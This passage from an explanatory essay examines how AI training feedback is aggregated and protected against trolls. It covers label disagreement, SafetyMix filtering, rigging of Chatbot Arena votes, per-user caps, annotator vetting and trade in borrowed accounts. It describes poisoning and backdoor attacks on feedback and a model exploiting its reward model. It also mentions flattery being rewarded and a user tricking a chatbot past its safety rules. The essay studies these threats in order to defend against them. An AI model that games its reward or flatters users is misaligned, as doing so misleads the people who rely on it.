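A panel with a low effective number of independent judges can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions in online shops. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it was more accurate than any of its members. Errors were more strongly correlated between two prompts for related models (ρ = 0.53) than between two unrelated models (ρ = 0.34), so adding a different model helped more than adding another prompt.

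An AI judge adds independence to a human panel if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the people. Three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as 1.9 independent judges. If an AI replaces one of them and its errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with those of the other two, the panel counts as about 2.3. If a second AI replaces another person and the two AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.56 with each other, the number falls to 2.0.

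The 0.1 is invented, and the true figure could be much higher. Many models learn from human preferences, so they may have learned the prejudice the company hoped they would correct. An AI judge also adds little if the human annotators are already consulting a similar chatbot. Kohli leaves open whether panels of humans and AIs would be more independent.

Greater independence doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Hossain and colleagues formed a panel of 11 from six leading models and five smaller ones, which raised the effective number to 3.8. This panel was less accurate than the three leading models from different companies on one set of comparisons (91.5% compared with 93.3%), but more accurate on another set about the safety of answers (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

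### When the minority is not mistaken

Some items, unlike those discussed so far, have more than one right answer. For example, the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" has two legitimate readings. If 55 annotators in 100 think the bird talks and 45 think the cage does, using the majority label means treating the 45 as mistaken. Barbara Plank argues in her 2022 paper *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that such disagreement often reflects real differences in interpretation or opinion, and that researchers lose information when they remove it as noise.

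Losing the record of disagreement is more serious when annotators disagree along social lines. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, ratings of toxic language varied with annotators' beliefs about race. When ratings vary this way, a majority label depends partly on whom the company hired, and the label alone does not show that other people would have chosen differently.

Suppose 15% of annotators recognise a certain phrase as a threat, while everyone else considers it harmless. A random panel of five has only a 2.7% chance of including at least three of these annotators. The majority therefore labels the phrase harmless in 97.3% of cases, and a model trained on these labels learns to classify it as harmless. Larger panels would be even less likely to label it a threat.

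DICES, a dataset that Google researchers and others published in 2023, keeps the individual safety ratings that a majority vote would remove, along with details of who gave them. Researchers can therefore check whether an answer that most people found safe seemed unsafe to a particular group. One part of the dataset contains 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans of different genders and ethnic groups. The other contains 990 conversations, each with about 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

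Measuring a small group's view of an item takes many ratings from that group, because estimates from only a few are imprecise. If 25 members of a group rate one conversation and half of them call it unsafe, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. A company that collects three or five judgements per item can't measure a minority's view of that item.

### Acting on a divided vote

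A system must act on some label. A filter has to either remove a message or leave it up, and a chatbot has to give one answer. But a company can keep all the votes until it has to make that decision. It can then choose a threshold based on the harm each kind of mistake would do, for example by hiding a message if 30% of annotators consider it a threat.

Keeping every vote also helps a reward model represent people's preferences more accurately. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score 0.41 higher than B's. If the company first reduces each panel of five to a majority label, A wins 68.3% of the time and the difference rises to 0.77. This makes the preference look almost twice as strong, even before optimisation strengthens it further.

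A single score still favours the larger group, so the company can also report results by group, such as how often a safety filter agrees with women and with men, or with annotators in India and in the United States. This shows who disagrees with the system, but the company must still decide whose judgement should count when the groups conflict, because more data cannot settle that question.

A low threshold preserves dissent but weakens security, because it gives more power to hostile annotators as well as to honest minorities. The table below uses the same 15% group and random panels of five. It also covers harmless messages that hostile annotators, who make up 5% of a different workforce, always report as threats.

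| Votes needed to hide a message | Threats hidden when only the 15% group recognises them | Harmless messages hidden by the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 55.6% | 22.6% |
| Two of five | 16.5% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 2.7% | 0.1% |

A majority vote eliminates almost all the false reports, but it also ignores nearly all the warnings from the minority. The votes alone don't show which dissenters are honest. Reputation scores penalise honest and dishonest dissenters alike for disagreeing with their colleagues, and colluders can imitate the consistent votes of a group that really shares a view.

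Asking annotators to explain their votes may help, since a reviewer can judge whether a phrase has the meaning they describe. Reporting results by group helps less against an attacker who lies about their group. Three false accounts added to a workforce of 100 supply about 3% of all votes, but if all three claim to belong to a group with ten real members, they supply 23% of that group's votes. To prevent this, the company would have to ask people to prove their ethnicity or religion, which many honest annotators would refuse to do.

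## What protects a system when only one person judges each item?

Majority votes, weighted votes and reputation scores all need several people to judge the same item. But a chatbot's conversations are usually private, so only one person sees each answer, and that person may not rate it. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that users of Meta's public chatbot gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only about 7% of its messages.

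Without a second vote on the same answer, a developer has to find other evidence about whether to trust the first one.

### Judging a user by their whole record

A system can use everything else the same user has submitted as one source of evidence. Ju, Xu and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), using a benchmark called SafetyMix. The task was to train a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Each training set had 200 messages, and each simulated user supplied and labelled about ten of them. Half the users were honest "helpers" and half were trolls. In the main experiment, the trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

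The most successful method worked as follows:

1. Divide the training messages into parts. Train a classifier on all but one part, have it label the part it hasn't seen, and repeat until every message has a predicted label.
2. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions, and discard everything from users who disagree too often.
3. Among the remaining users, discard the individual messages whose labels disagree with the predictions.
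4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

The researchers compared this with using only the second step or only the third. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, where random guessing would score 50%. "Perfect removal" means discarding exactly the right data, which is possible only because the trolls are simulated.

| Method | No trolls | Trolls who reverse labels | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who send only hard unsafe messages, marked safe |
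|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Removing messages | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Removing users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Removing both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Removing both users and messages cut the error rate from 31% to 12% when trolls reversed labels. Removing users was less effective than removing single messages, partly because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. Even the combined method was wasteful, since only 54% of what it removed was bad data.

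A longer record helps because a single disagreement with the classifier is weak evidence. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, it will disagree with 20% of an honest user's correct labels and 68% of the labels from a troll who lies 80% of the time. Removing everyone with at least five disagreements in ten messages would then remove 94% of the trolls and only 3% of the honest users. But an attacker who lies about one message in ten and labels the rest correctly would have only a 7% chance of being removed.

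Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler method that removes messages one at a time but takes the user's other messages into account. Each message x gets the score

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g$$

where f(x) is the probability the classifier gives to the user's label, g is the average of that probability over the user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5, the developer removes messages that score below 0.5, and the classifier gives a 60% probability to a label. If the user's other labels average 80%, the score is 0.7 and the message stays. If they average 30%, the score is 0.45 and it goes. This method reduced the error rate to 15% against trolls who reversed labels and did no harm when there were no trolls.

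### Why filtering made one attack worse

Every filter failed against trolls who sent only hard unsafe messages and marked them safe. These messages contained no obvious swear words, so a reader had to understand their meaning to see they were unsafe. The combined method raised the error rate from 21% to 28%.

The filters judge users' labels with classifiers trained on the same users' labels. The helpers in this test never sent hard unsafe messages, so everything the classifiers learned about such messages came from the trolls. A classifier trained on some of the trolls' false labels will tend to accept the others, and may then disagree with honest users who correctly mark a similar message unsafe. This may explain why the filter that removes single messages found only 12% of the bad data, and why 71% of what it removed was good.

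This can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing whole users eliminated 63% of the bad data and none of the good data, yet it produced the highest error rate, 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that a lack of correctly labelled hard examples and an imbalance between safe and unsafe labels contributed to the problem, but they did not find a solution.

They consider this kind of attack realistic, and conversations with BlenderBot 3 suggest why. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all human messages, to be rude or inappropriate. The people who wrote these messages had not labelled them, so a system that treated unlabelled messages as safe would have learned from the abuse in the same way.

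The researchers tested their methods on these conversations using a classifier already trained on other data, so the trolls had not influenced it. Taking a user's other messages into account again identified bad messages better than judging each one alone. The methods are meant for situations where only one person judges each item, but checking them required repeated judgements. Three crowdworkers judged each of 527 messages, and the researchers used the majority vote to decide which were bad. They also mixed in a conversation with a known answer and discarded the work of anyone who got it wrong.

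The study used small models and simulated trolls who made up half of all users, probably a far larger share than most services face. It also covered only one round of training. Ju and colleagues left open whether errors would grow or correct themselves if the system kept learning from new conversations.

### Limiting each user's influence

A developer who can't tell which users are lying can still limit how much each user contributes. Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses supply a large share of the training data. A developer can cap the number of examples from each user or give less weight to each additional example from the same user.

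Suppose a service collects a million honest ratings, 400 of them on answers about one medicine. An attacker adds 600 false ratings on answers about that medicine, which make up 0.06% of all ratings but 60% of those about the medicine. If the false ratings all come from one account, a cap of 20 ratings per user reduces the attacker's share of the medicine ratings to about 5%. But if the attacker submits three ratings from each of 200 accounts, the cap has no effect.

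A cap of one rating per user on each subject would do better, leaving the attacker with 200 votes, or a third of those about the medicine. But the developer would have to sort ratings by subject, and the attacker could get back to 60% by using 600 accounts. Bursztein notes that limits on accounts and addresses are a major reason black markets for them exist.

How much protection a cap gives therefore depends on the price of an account. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studied this for Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. The site hides which models wrote the two answers until the user has voted, but the paper found that a simple program could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy, mostly from their wording. An attacker could then vote for that model whenever it appeared.

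The researchers simulated such attacks on a copy of the site's records, which held about 1.7 million votes. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes but about 45,000 prompts, because the site picks models at random and the attacker has to wait for the right one. Of the models they tested, the lowest-ranked needed only 381 votes to rise four places. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of votes could improve a model's position, particularly if the attacker also voted on pairs that did not include that model. Those votes help because the site calculates all the scores together.

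The first study gives the cost of an attack as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here N is the number of prompts or votes the attacker needs, m is the number the site allows per account, and the three costs are for an account, a single action and the program that recognises the model. Without defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the attack costs about $440, nearly all of it for the program.

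Requiring a login makes each account more expensive for an attacker, and limiting how much each account can do means the attacker needs more of them. The site could also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. The attacker would then have to prepare for each new prompt, which would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or about $99,000 for the 45,000 prompts needed to reach first place.

In the medicine example, the attacker doesn't need a recognition program because the subject of an answer is obvious. If each account gets one vote per subject and costs $2 (an invented price), the 600 votes would cost $1,200. This would deter a casual troll, but not a company with a competing drug.

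The researchers also tried to identify attackers by their votes. Honest users tend to prefer the same models, so someone who votes at random when the target model is absent soon looks unusual. An attacker can avoid this by following the published rankings on all other pairs. To catch such attackers, the site could publish slightly false rankings and look for people whose votes match them, but this would mislead honest readers too. The researchers concluded that no defence could stop someone with enough money to hire many real people. When the study appeared in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings.

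### Giving users' votes a smaller role

A company can also give users' ratings less weight. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators' preferences provided the main reward signal. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would keep talking or react with a thumbs-up, but judged them unsuitable for training the chatbots directly.

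Meta used its predictions of user ratings only as additional scores when choosing which of several generated answers to train on, for reasons unrelated to trolls. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the predictions rewarded flattery. Users also tended to rate the final answer rather than a clarifying question, which favoured long answers over useful questions.

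This also limits what an attacker can achieve with false votes, but it makes honest votes less useful. If users know something that annotators don't, the chatbot will learn less of it.

Meta also filtered its training conversations, removing unsafe messages, personal information and near-duplicates, and capping each character at 3% of the conversations. The cap stops a popular character from dominating, but it would not stop one person from using many characters. Nie and colleagues list no limit on the share of training data from one user.

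### Checking the new model before release

A developer can also check the trained model for damage without knowing who caused it. Bursztein recommends comparing each new model with the previous one. The developer can run both on the same messages and hide the new model's output from users, or release the new model to a small share of users.

Meta typically tested each update for a week by giving the new model to about 10% of users and keeping another 10% on the old one. Seven of the eight versions it released this way increased how much people used the chatbots. The other, version 12, brought almost no new use and reduced activity among active users by 2.9%.

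Meta's reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from Meta's own testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and Meta now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning. False votes from the public might produce a similar gap if they affected enough conversations.

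The attack on the medicine would probably pass these tests. If 0.04% of conversations concern the medicine, a comparison of 10,000 conversations will include about four. If the new model also answers differently in 5% of all conversations for harmless reasons, four more changes among 500 would not be noticeable in the total, though they might stand out if the developer sorted the changes by subject. Releasing the model to some users would not help much either, because most people who ask about a medicine can't tell that the answer is false. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on some users before releasing it, and their reactions were positive.

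Bursztein's third recommendation is a "golden dataset", a fixed set of normal examples and known attacks that every new model must handle correctly before release. Attackers can't change its answers by voting. The dataset also protects against gradual damage. If an attack makes a model 2 percentage points worse on some subject with each release, and the developer investigates only changes of 3 points or more, ten comparisons with the previous model will miss a total decline of 20 points. Testing each model on the fixed set would show the decline, if the set covered that subject.

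That condition is hard to meet. If a developer picks 2,000 test questions at random from users' conversations, there is a 45% chance that none concerns the medicine. If one does, a wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.05 percentage points, so the developer would need a rule that the model must get certain questions right regardless of its overall score. A fixed test set works best for harms that someone has foreseen, so it will usually miss a backdoor.

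### Getting a second opinion on a sample

A developer can restore some redundancy by asking paid annotators to judge answers that users have already rated. Shuster and colleagues did this for a sample of BlenderBot 3's messages, with three crowdworkers per message. The crowdworkers agreed with 79% of the users' dislikes and 70% of the likes.

These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers counted a message as disliked if even one of the three crowdworkers disliked it. If each crowdworker mistakenly disliked 10% of good messages, at least one of the three would dislike 27% of them. That alone could explain nearly all of the disagreement with users' likes. The disagreement over dislikes is more informative, since none of the three crowdworkers objected to 21% of the messages that users had disliked. The researchers did not establish whether these users were hostile or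 careless, or just wanted something different.

Paid annotators can still misjudge what the user wanted. Using them also reduces the user's privacy, because someone else has to read the conversation. Meta removes identifying information from the conversation before annotators see it.

Checking a random sample gives a good estimate of how reliable the feedback is overall, but rarely uncovers a small attack. In the medicine example, a random sample of 2,000 ratings would contain about one false vote from the attacker. If the developer noticed that ratings about the medicine had risen from 400 to 1,000 and checked 50 of the 1,000, about 30 would be false. An attacker could make the rise harder to notice by spreading the votes over several months.

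Second opinions may be more useful for testing than for training. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare pairs of answers from real users' conversations and trained reward models on those comparisons.

| Reward model | Accuracy on single judgements | Accuracy where all three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |
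| Trained only on unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% |

Training on single judgements worked as well as training on unanimous ones, but the improvement barely showed when the test used single judgements. This is compatible with Dorner and Hardt's result in favour of single labels for testing, because their result assumes that the money saved buys more test items. The unanimous pairs were probably also easier to judge.

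An AI model can provide a cheaper second opinion. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) used one to decide whether a user's comment should affect everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the complaint is reasonable, but a chatbot shouldn't start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

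Other feedback is sincere but misleading. *WildReward* (2026), which built a dataset of about 186,000 answers and users' reactions to them, found that people often react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a request. Correcting for this affected few examples but clearly improved the reward model on safety tests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which a real user praised a chatbot after tricking it into breaking its safety rules.

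Such filters can recognise a matter of taste or a harmful request without any information about the user. A false vote about a medicine is harder to recognise, because the AI needs the right answer to check it against, and the AI may have learned the same falsehood from the same feedback.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops and data poisoning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data.

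Article 10 requires developers to manage their data, including its annotation and labelling, and to look for and reduce harmful biases. Neither article specifies how many people must judge each item or limits how much one user may contribute.

The rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, with separate dates for two groups of systems.

| High-risk systems | Articles 10 and 15 apply from |
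|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The sensitive uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A typical case would be a program that ranks job applicants and keeps learning from recruiters' choices, because often only one recruiter judges each application. A spam filter or general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it learns from its users, so these two articles will not cover most of the clicks and ratings discussed here.

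The 2026 regulation also lets some products satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. High-risk systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

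## What can vetting of annotators prevent?

Vetting paid annotators keeps out many people who lack the skill or patience for the job. It is much less effective against a capable person who wants to do harm, and it can also exclude honest people.

Before hiring annotators, a company can check applicants' identities and work histories, give them a test, and compare their answers with those of its own researchers. During the work, it can mix in gold questions (items with known answers), ask other workers to review what annotators submit, and remove annotators who do badly.

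### Identity and credentials

Recent projects that hire specialists first look at their careers. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of how well AI does professional work, experts needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The suppliers for *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) tested applicants' skills, reviewed their previous employers, and had a recruiter or an AI interview them. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of AI video production, accepted 20 of about 50 candidates after a portfolio review, a short video interview and a practice exercise. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), Mercor interviewed experts for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the best of them to complete an assessment of one to two hours.

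These projects needed at most a few hundred people and produced tests for AI models, not preference data. Large preference projects can't vet every annotator so closely, but some set minimum qualifications. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Checks have also spread to ordinary data work. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a writer describes an AI interview with Mercor, followed by a job offer that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

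Verifying annotators' degrees can prevent one of the failures at Scale AI, where many contributors to an expert project lacked the required ones. But a degree is weak evidence of how carefully someone will read the two-hundredth answer of the day.

### Entry tests

The classic example of vetting is OpenAI's selection of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues labelled a set of texts for sensitive content, ranked some chatbot answers, and measured how often applicants agreed with their labels and rankings. They also scored applicants' own answers to sensitive prompts. The pass marks were flexible, and the researchers used their judgement to make the final choice.

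Meta set stricter rules a year later. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests, the first of which took 50 minutes.

| Model | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Flag sensitive text and rank answers | About 75% agreement with the researchers |
| InstructGPT | Write answers to sensitive prompts | About 6 out of 7 |
| Llama 2 | Grammar, then reading and writing | 90%, then an average of 4 |
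| Llama 2 | 42 questions, mainly on sensitive topics and ranking | 80% agreement, and 4 out of 5 for written answers |
| Llama 2 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | More than 26 in agreement with the team |
| Llama 2 | Write answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, notes that it is unclear whether Meta gave these tests to the people who compared answers or only to those who wrote them. Meta also didn't publish how many annotators it hired.

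A more recent account comes from *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models. The seventy applicants for its external annotation jobs rated answers, corrected faulty ones, wrote better ones and explained their low ratings. All annotators, including the project's own staff, then judged 100 items that experts had already labelled, received individual feedback, and could continue only if they agreed with the experts often enough. The project did not publish the threshold.

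A test with a high pass mark can separate skilled applicants from less skilled ones quite well. An applicant who agrees with Meta's team on 90% of such questions has an 81% chance of passing the 31-question test. At 80% agreement, the chance falls to 23%. Shorter tests are less reliable. *A Good Talk Does not Look like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of videos explaining research papers, accepted annotators who answered at least seven of ten background questions correctly. Someone with a 50% chance on each question would pass 17% of the time. The study told applicants to rely on their own knowledge, but anyone taking such a test at home can look up the answers.

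There is little evidence that entry tests improve the final labels. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the tested group. The test therefore wasn't necessary for high agreement, but the untested group's labels may not have been better, because people can agree on a bad answer.

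*THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) describes several versions of an entry test for people who label emotions in recordings. From the first pilot to the final version, the share of applicants who passed rose from 40% to 55.9%, and a standard measure of their agreement rose from 37.9% to 41.3%. The researchers had also tried adding three harder questions, but dropped them because they seemed to produce inconsistent answers. They concluded that stricter tests bring only marginal gains.

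### What gold questions can detect

Gold questions continue the test during the work, when an annotator may be tired or bored. Suppose 5% of items are gold and cover the same mix of subjects as the rest. After 100 items, the company removes anyone who has failed at least two of the five gold questions. After 1,000 items, it removes anyone who has failed at least ten of 50. The table compares three annotators. The third works like the first but always lies about one medicine, which is the subject of 1% of the items.

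| Annotator | Chance of removal after 100 items | Chance of removal after 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, wrong on 5% of items | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| Wrong on half of all items | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| Wrong on 5%, and lies about the medicine | 3.1% | 0.06% |

The second annotator fails about half of the gold questions, which is hard to miss. The liar is almost as safe as the honest annotator, because few gold questions concern the medicine. If a share g of the items is gold and a share s of the gold questions concerns the medicine, the chance of meeting at least one such question in n items is

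$$1-(1-s)^{gn}$$

The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% for 100 items and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% for 1,000. The company would need about 6,000 items from this person for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Even then, a single failure would look like an ordinary mistake.

The company could catch this liar by writing more gold questions about the medicine. If ten of the 50 were about it, the liar would fail all ten. But the company has to know which subjects to choose. To catch someone planting a backdoor, it would have to include the secret trigger in a gold question.

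The difficulty of the questions matters too. Some projects use attention checks, which are so easy that only someone who isn't reading should fail. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of a request for a school science essay, where one answer is an essay and the others are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. A saboteur who reads the answers will recognise the check and choose the essay. Gold questions that resemble ordinary items are harder to recognise, but honest annotators fail them more often. Workers can also share the questions, after which passing shows only that someone has seen the answer.

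A removal rule can also miss careless annotators if they see too few checks. During training for Community Alignment, 9.4% of tasks were attention checks, and the project removed anyone who failed two. But the training had only ten tasks, so about one check on average, and many careless people may never have had the chance to fail twice.

The project also divided annotators into groups of about 500 and let a group start the real work only once it had passed 85% of its checks. Each check had four possible answers, so someone who guesses fails three checks in four. A group could therefore pass even if a fifth of its members guessed, as long as everyone else passed every check.

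### Review by other workers

Reviewers check ordinary items, so they can find a lie on a subject that no gold question covers. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated video, annotators first did 30 practice items. Reviewers then checked a random 20% of each batch, and if more than 10% of the checked answers were wrong, a different annotator redid the whole batch.

In the medicine example, a 20% check of 1,000 items would include at least one of the ten false answers 89% of the time, compared with 39.5% for gold questions. But it would include only about two on average. Those two and the annotator's ordinary mistakes would give an error rate of about 6%, so the batch would pass. To catch the liar, reviewers would have to notice that two answers about the same medicine were wrong in the same way, and that this mattered more than the other mistakes.

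Reviewers also need to know the subject. *LiveClin* (2026), a medical test for AI models, used 239 licensed physicians, with senior physicians reviewing the first group's assessments. The two groups disagreed on only 8.7% of cases. But the senior physicians could see the first assessments, so they may have agreed more readily than if they had judged the cases independently.

A preference comparison gives a reviewer little to examine, so Community Alignment asked annotators to explain their choices in writing for 28% of comparisons in the main phase. Auditors rated samples of the explanations, and the project removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have written them with AI. This is a good way to find people who click without thinking. It also makes sabotage more work, but a saboteur can often find a plausible argument for the worse answer.

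### The trade in accounts

An identity check is useful only if the person who passes it also does the work. AlgorithmWatch found Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy, sell and rent accounts for AI training work, mostly on Scale AI's platform Outlier. The motive is usually money, because Outlier pays much more for work from Europe or North America than for work from Kenya or India. A worker in Nairobi can earn more on a Canadian's account, even after giving the owner a share.

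The reporters tested the market by posing as participants. As "Bartolome", who had a Spanish phone number, they let a man with a Kenyan number start opening an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. He used a residential proxy, which makes an internet connection appear to come from someone's home, because companies can easily recognise ordinary VPNs. Outlier sent a confirmation to the Spanish phone and then asked for a photo ID. The reporters stopped there. The man said he prepared ten accounts a day for work.

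Another seller took $100 for a verified account, demanded $50 more and never delivered it, so some of the trade is fraud against buyers. When the reporters offered workers 40% of an account's earnings, six people from Kenya responded. One said the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. Another said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

These claims come from people trying to sell something or get work, and they don't show how much of Outlier's data comes from borrowed accounts. But the claims are consistent with one another, and one worker sent images showing the Italian connection he had used. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. It did not directly say whether it could be sure that the person who signs up does the work.

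Borrowed accounts weaken some checks more than others. Gold questions and reviews still work, because they test whoever is using the account. One of the Kenyan workers said that accounts get suspended mainly for poor work. But background checks, degrees and entry tests describe the account's owner, who may never see an item. Removing an account is also less effective, since the worker can rent another. A team that runs 40 accounts can outvote honest annotators, just as colluders can.

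### Skill and intent

Tests of ability don't measure intent. A saboteur wants to pass the entry test, and will pass more easily if they understand the work well. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers had already found work training models for various AI companies. An honest recruit may also become careless or resentful months after the last interview.

A company can still limit the damage a new or unknown annotator can do. PLLuM gave all prompts on controversial, toxic or hostile subjects to annotators at one of its partner institutes, who had received extra training, and gave outside contractors only neutral ones. This was mainly to protect contractors from distressing material and to have experts judge difficult cases, but it would also keep a hostile contractor away from the most sensitive subjects. It wouldn't stop someone from lying about a medicine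 if the question looked like a neutral request for facts, and it would give a hostile insider more influence.

### Removing honest workers

Strict rules also exclude honest people. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI models that judge video, made 10% of its items attention checks and discarded all the ratings of any worker who failed one. Suppose a careful worker misclicks on one check in 100. The chance that the project has discarded all their work is 10% after 100 items and 63% after 1,000. The rule does little harm in a short study but would eventually exclude most honest people from a long one.

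Rules that exclude workers for suspicious answer patterns have a similar problem. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shopping, excluded some workers partly because they chose the same option too often. The five it lists gave their most common answer 65% to 72% of the time. As with the workers who gave every document the same label, they may have been lazy, or that answer may have been right that often.

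Accusations of using AI are even harder to judge. Suppose 2% of a workforce of 10,000 secretly use a chatbot, and reviewers catch 80% of them but also wrongly accuse 1% of the honest workers. They would catch 160 cheats and accuse 98 honest people, so 38% of the accused would be innocent. If 10% of the workforce cheated, the innocent share would be only 10%. A company that thinks cheating is rare should therefore demand more evidence before it dismisses anyone.

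Secrecy makes monitoring effective, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. Reviewers on OpenAI projects must not tell suspects why they were flagged, so an honest contractor can't explain that they work quickly because they know the subject, or that they have always used a lot of dashes.

Public data on how often annotators are wrongly dismissed is lacking. Community Alignment removed more than 350 annotators, while 3,603 contributed to the dataset. Its account gives no estimate of how many removals were mistaken. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, lists loss of access to work and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems of US data workers. Workers who don't know how the company measures their work can't correct it before losing access.

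Other projects investigate before they remove anyone. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of feedback on fiction, researchers checked each annotator's speed and agreement with others after every batch, then manually graded the work of anyone whose results were unusual. They discarded work only from annotators who failed these checks, and had others redo about 360 responses. PLLuM's senior reviewers gave feedback or asked for an explanation when they saw inconsistent ratings. If someone skipped many items, they checked whether the items were too hard or the workload too heavy. Investigating takes more work than automatic removal, but it also helps project staff see when their own instructions are at fault.

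### A narrower range of views

Every test that compares applicants with researchers favours people who think like the researchers. This is harmless if the questions have clear answers, but many comparisons between outputs don't. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI project on summaries in which the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so some of them might have failed a test that required 75% agreement with a colleague.

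Suppose two equally careful applicants take a test like Meta's, with 31 questions and a pass mark of 27. Both normally agree with the researchers 90% of the time, but the second understands a dialect that the researchers mistake for abuse, and so disagrees with them on four questions. The first has an 81% chance of passing, while the second must match the researchers on all 27 remaining questions and has a 6% chance. If a fifth of the applicants understand the dialect, they will make up less than 2% of those who pass. The company will see high agreement among its annotators and have almost nobody left who could point out the mistake.

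OpenAI tried to avoid this kind of gap. For legal reasons it couldn't select contractors by demographic group, so it asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. Only 19 contractors answered its later survey about their backgrounds. About three-quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and none was over 64. Without the same information about rejected applicants, we can't tell whether the test or the job market produced this mix.

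Requiring credentials can narrow the pool of annotators more directly. *ProfBench* (2025), a test of professional knowledge, generally required its scientists to have a doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities and its consultants to have worked at a leading firm. Of its 38 annotators, 31 lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. This may not matter for chemistry, but it could for judging business advice. HelpSteer3-Preference also set minimum qualifications, yet its annotators came from many countries, partly because it hired for 13 languages.

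Community Alignment tried hardest to keep a range of views. It told annotators to follow their own opinions, and its checks tested their attention and their explanations, not whether they agreed with the researchers. It also aimed to match the population of AI users in five countries. Even so, 69% of its Indian annotators were men, although the target was half. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English, partly so that the supplier's staff could check their explanations. The researchers recruited a second time, then selected 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators to form groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education.

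## What can the education of annotators prevent?

Once a company has chosen its annotators, it can teach them by writing clearer rules, showing worked examples, correcting practice answers, or warning them about their own biases. Most studies of these methods measure agreement between annotators. Fewer measure accuracy, which requires right answers to compare with.

### Written rules

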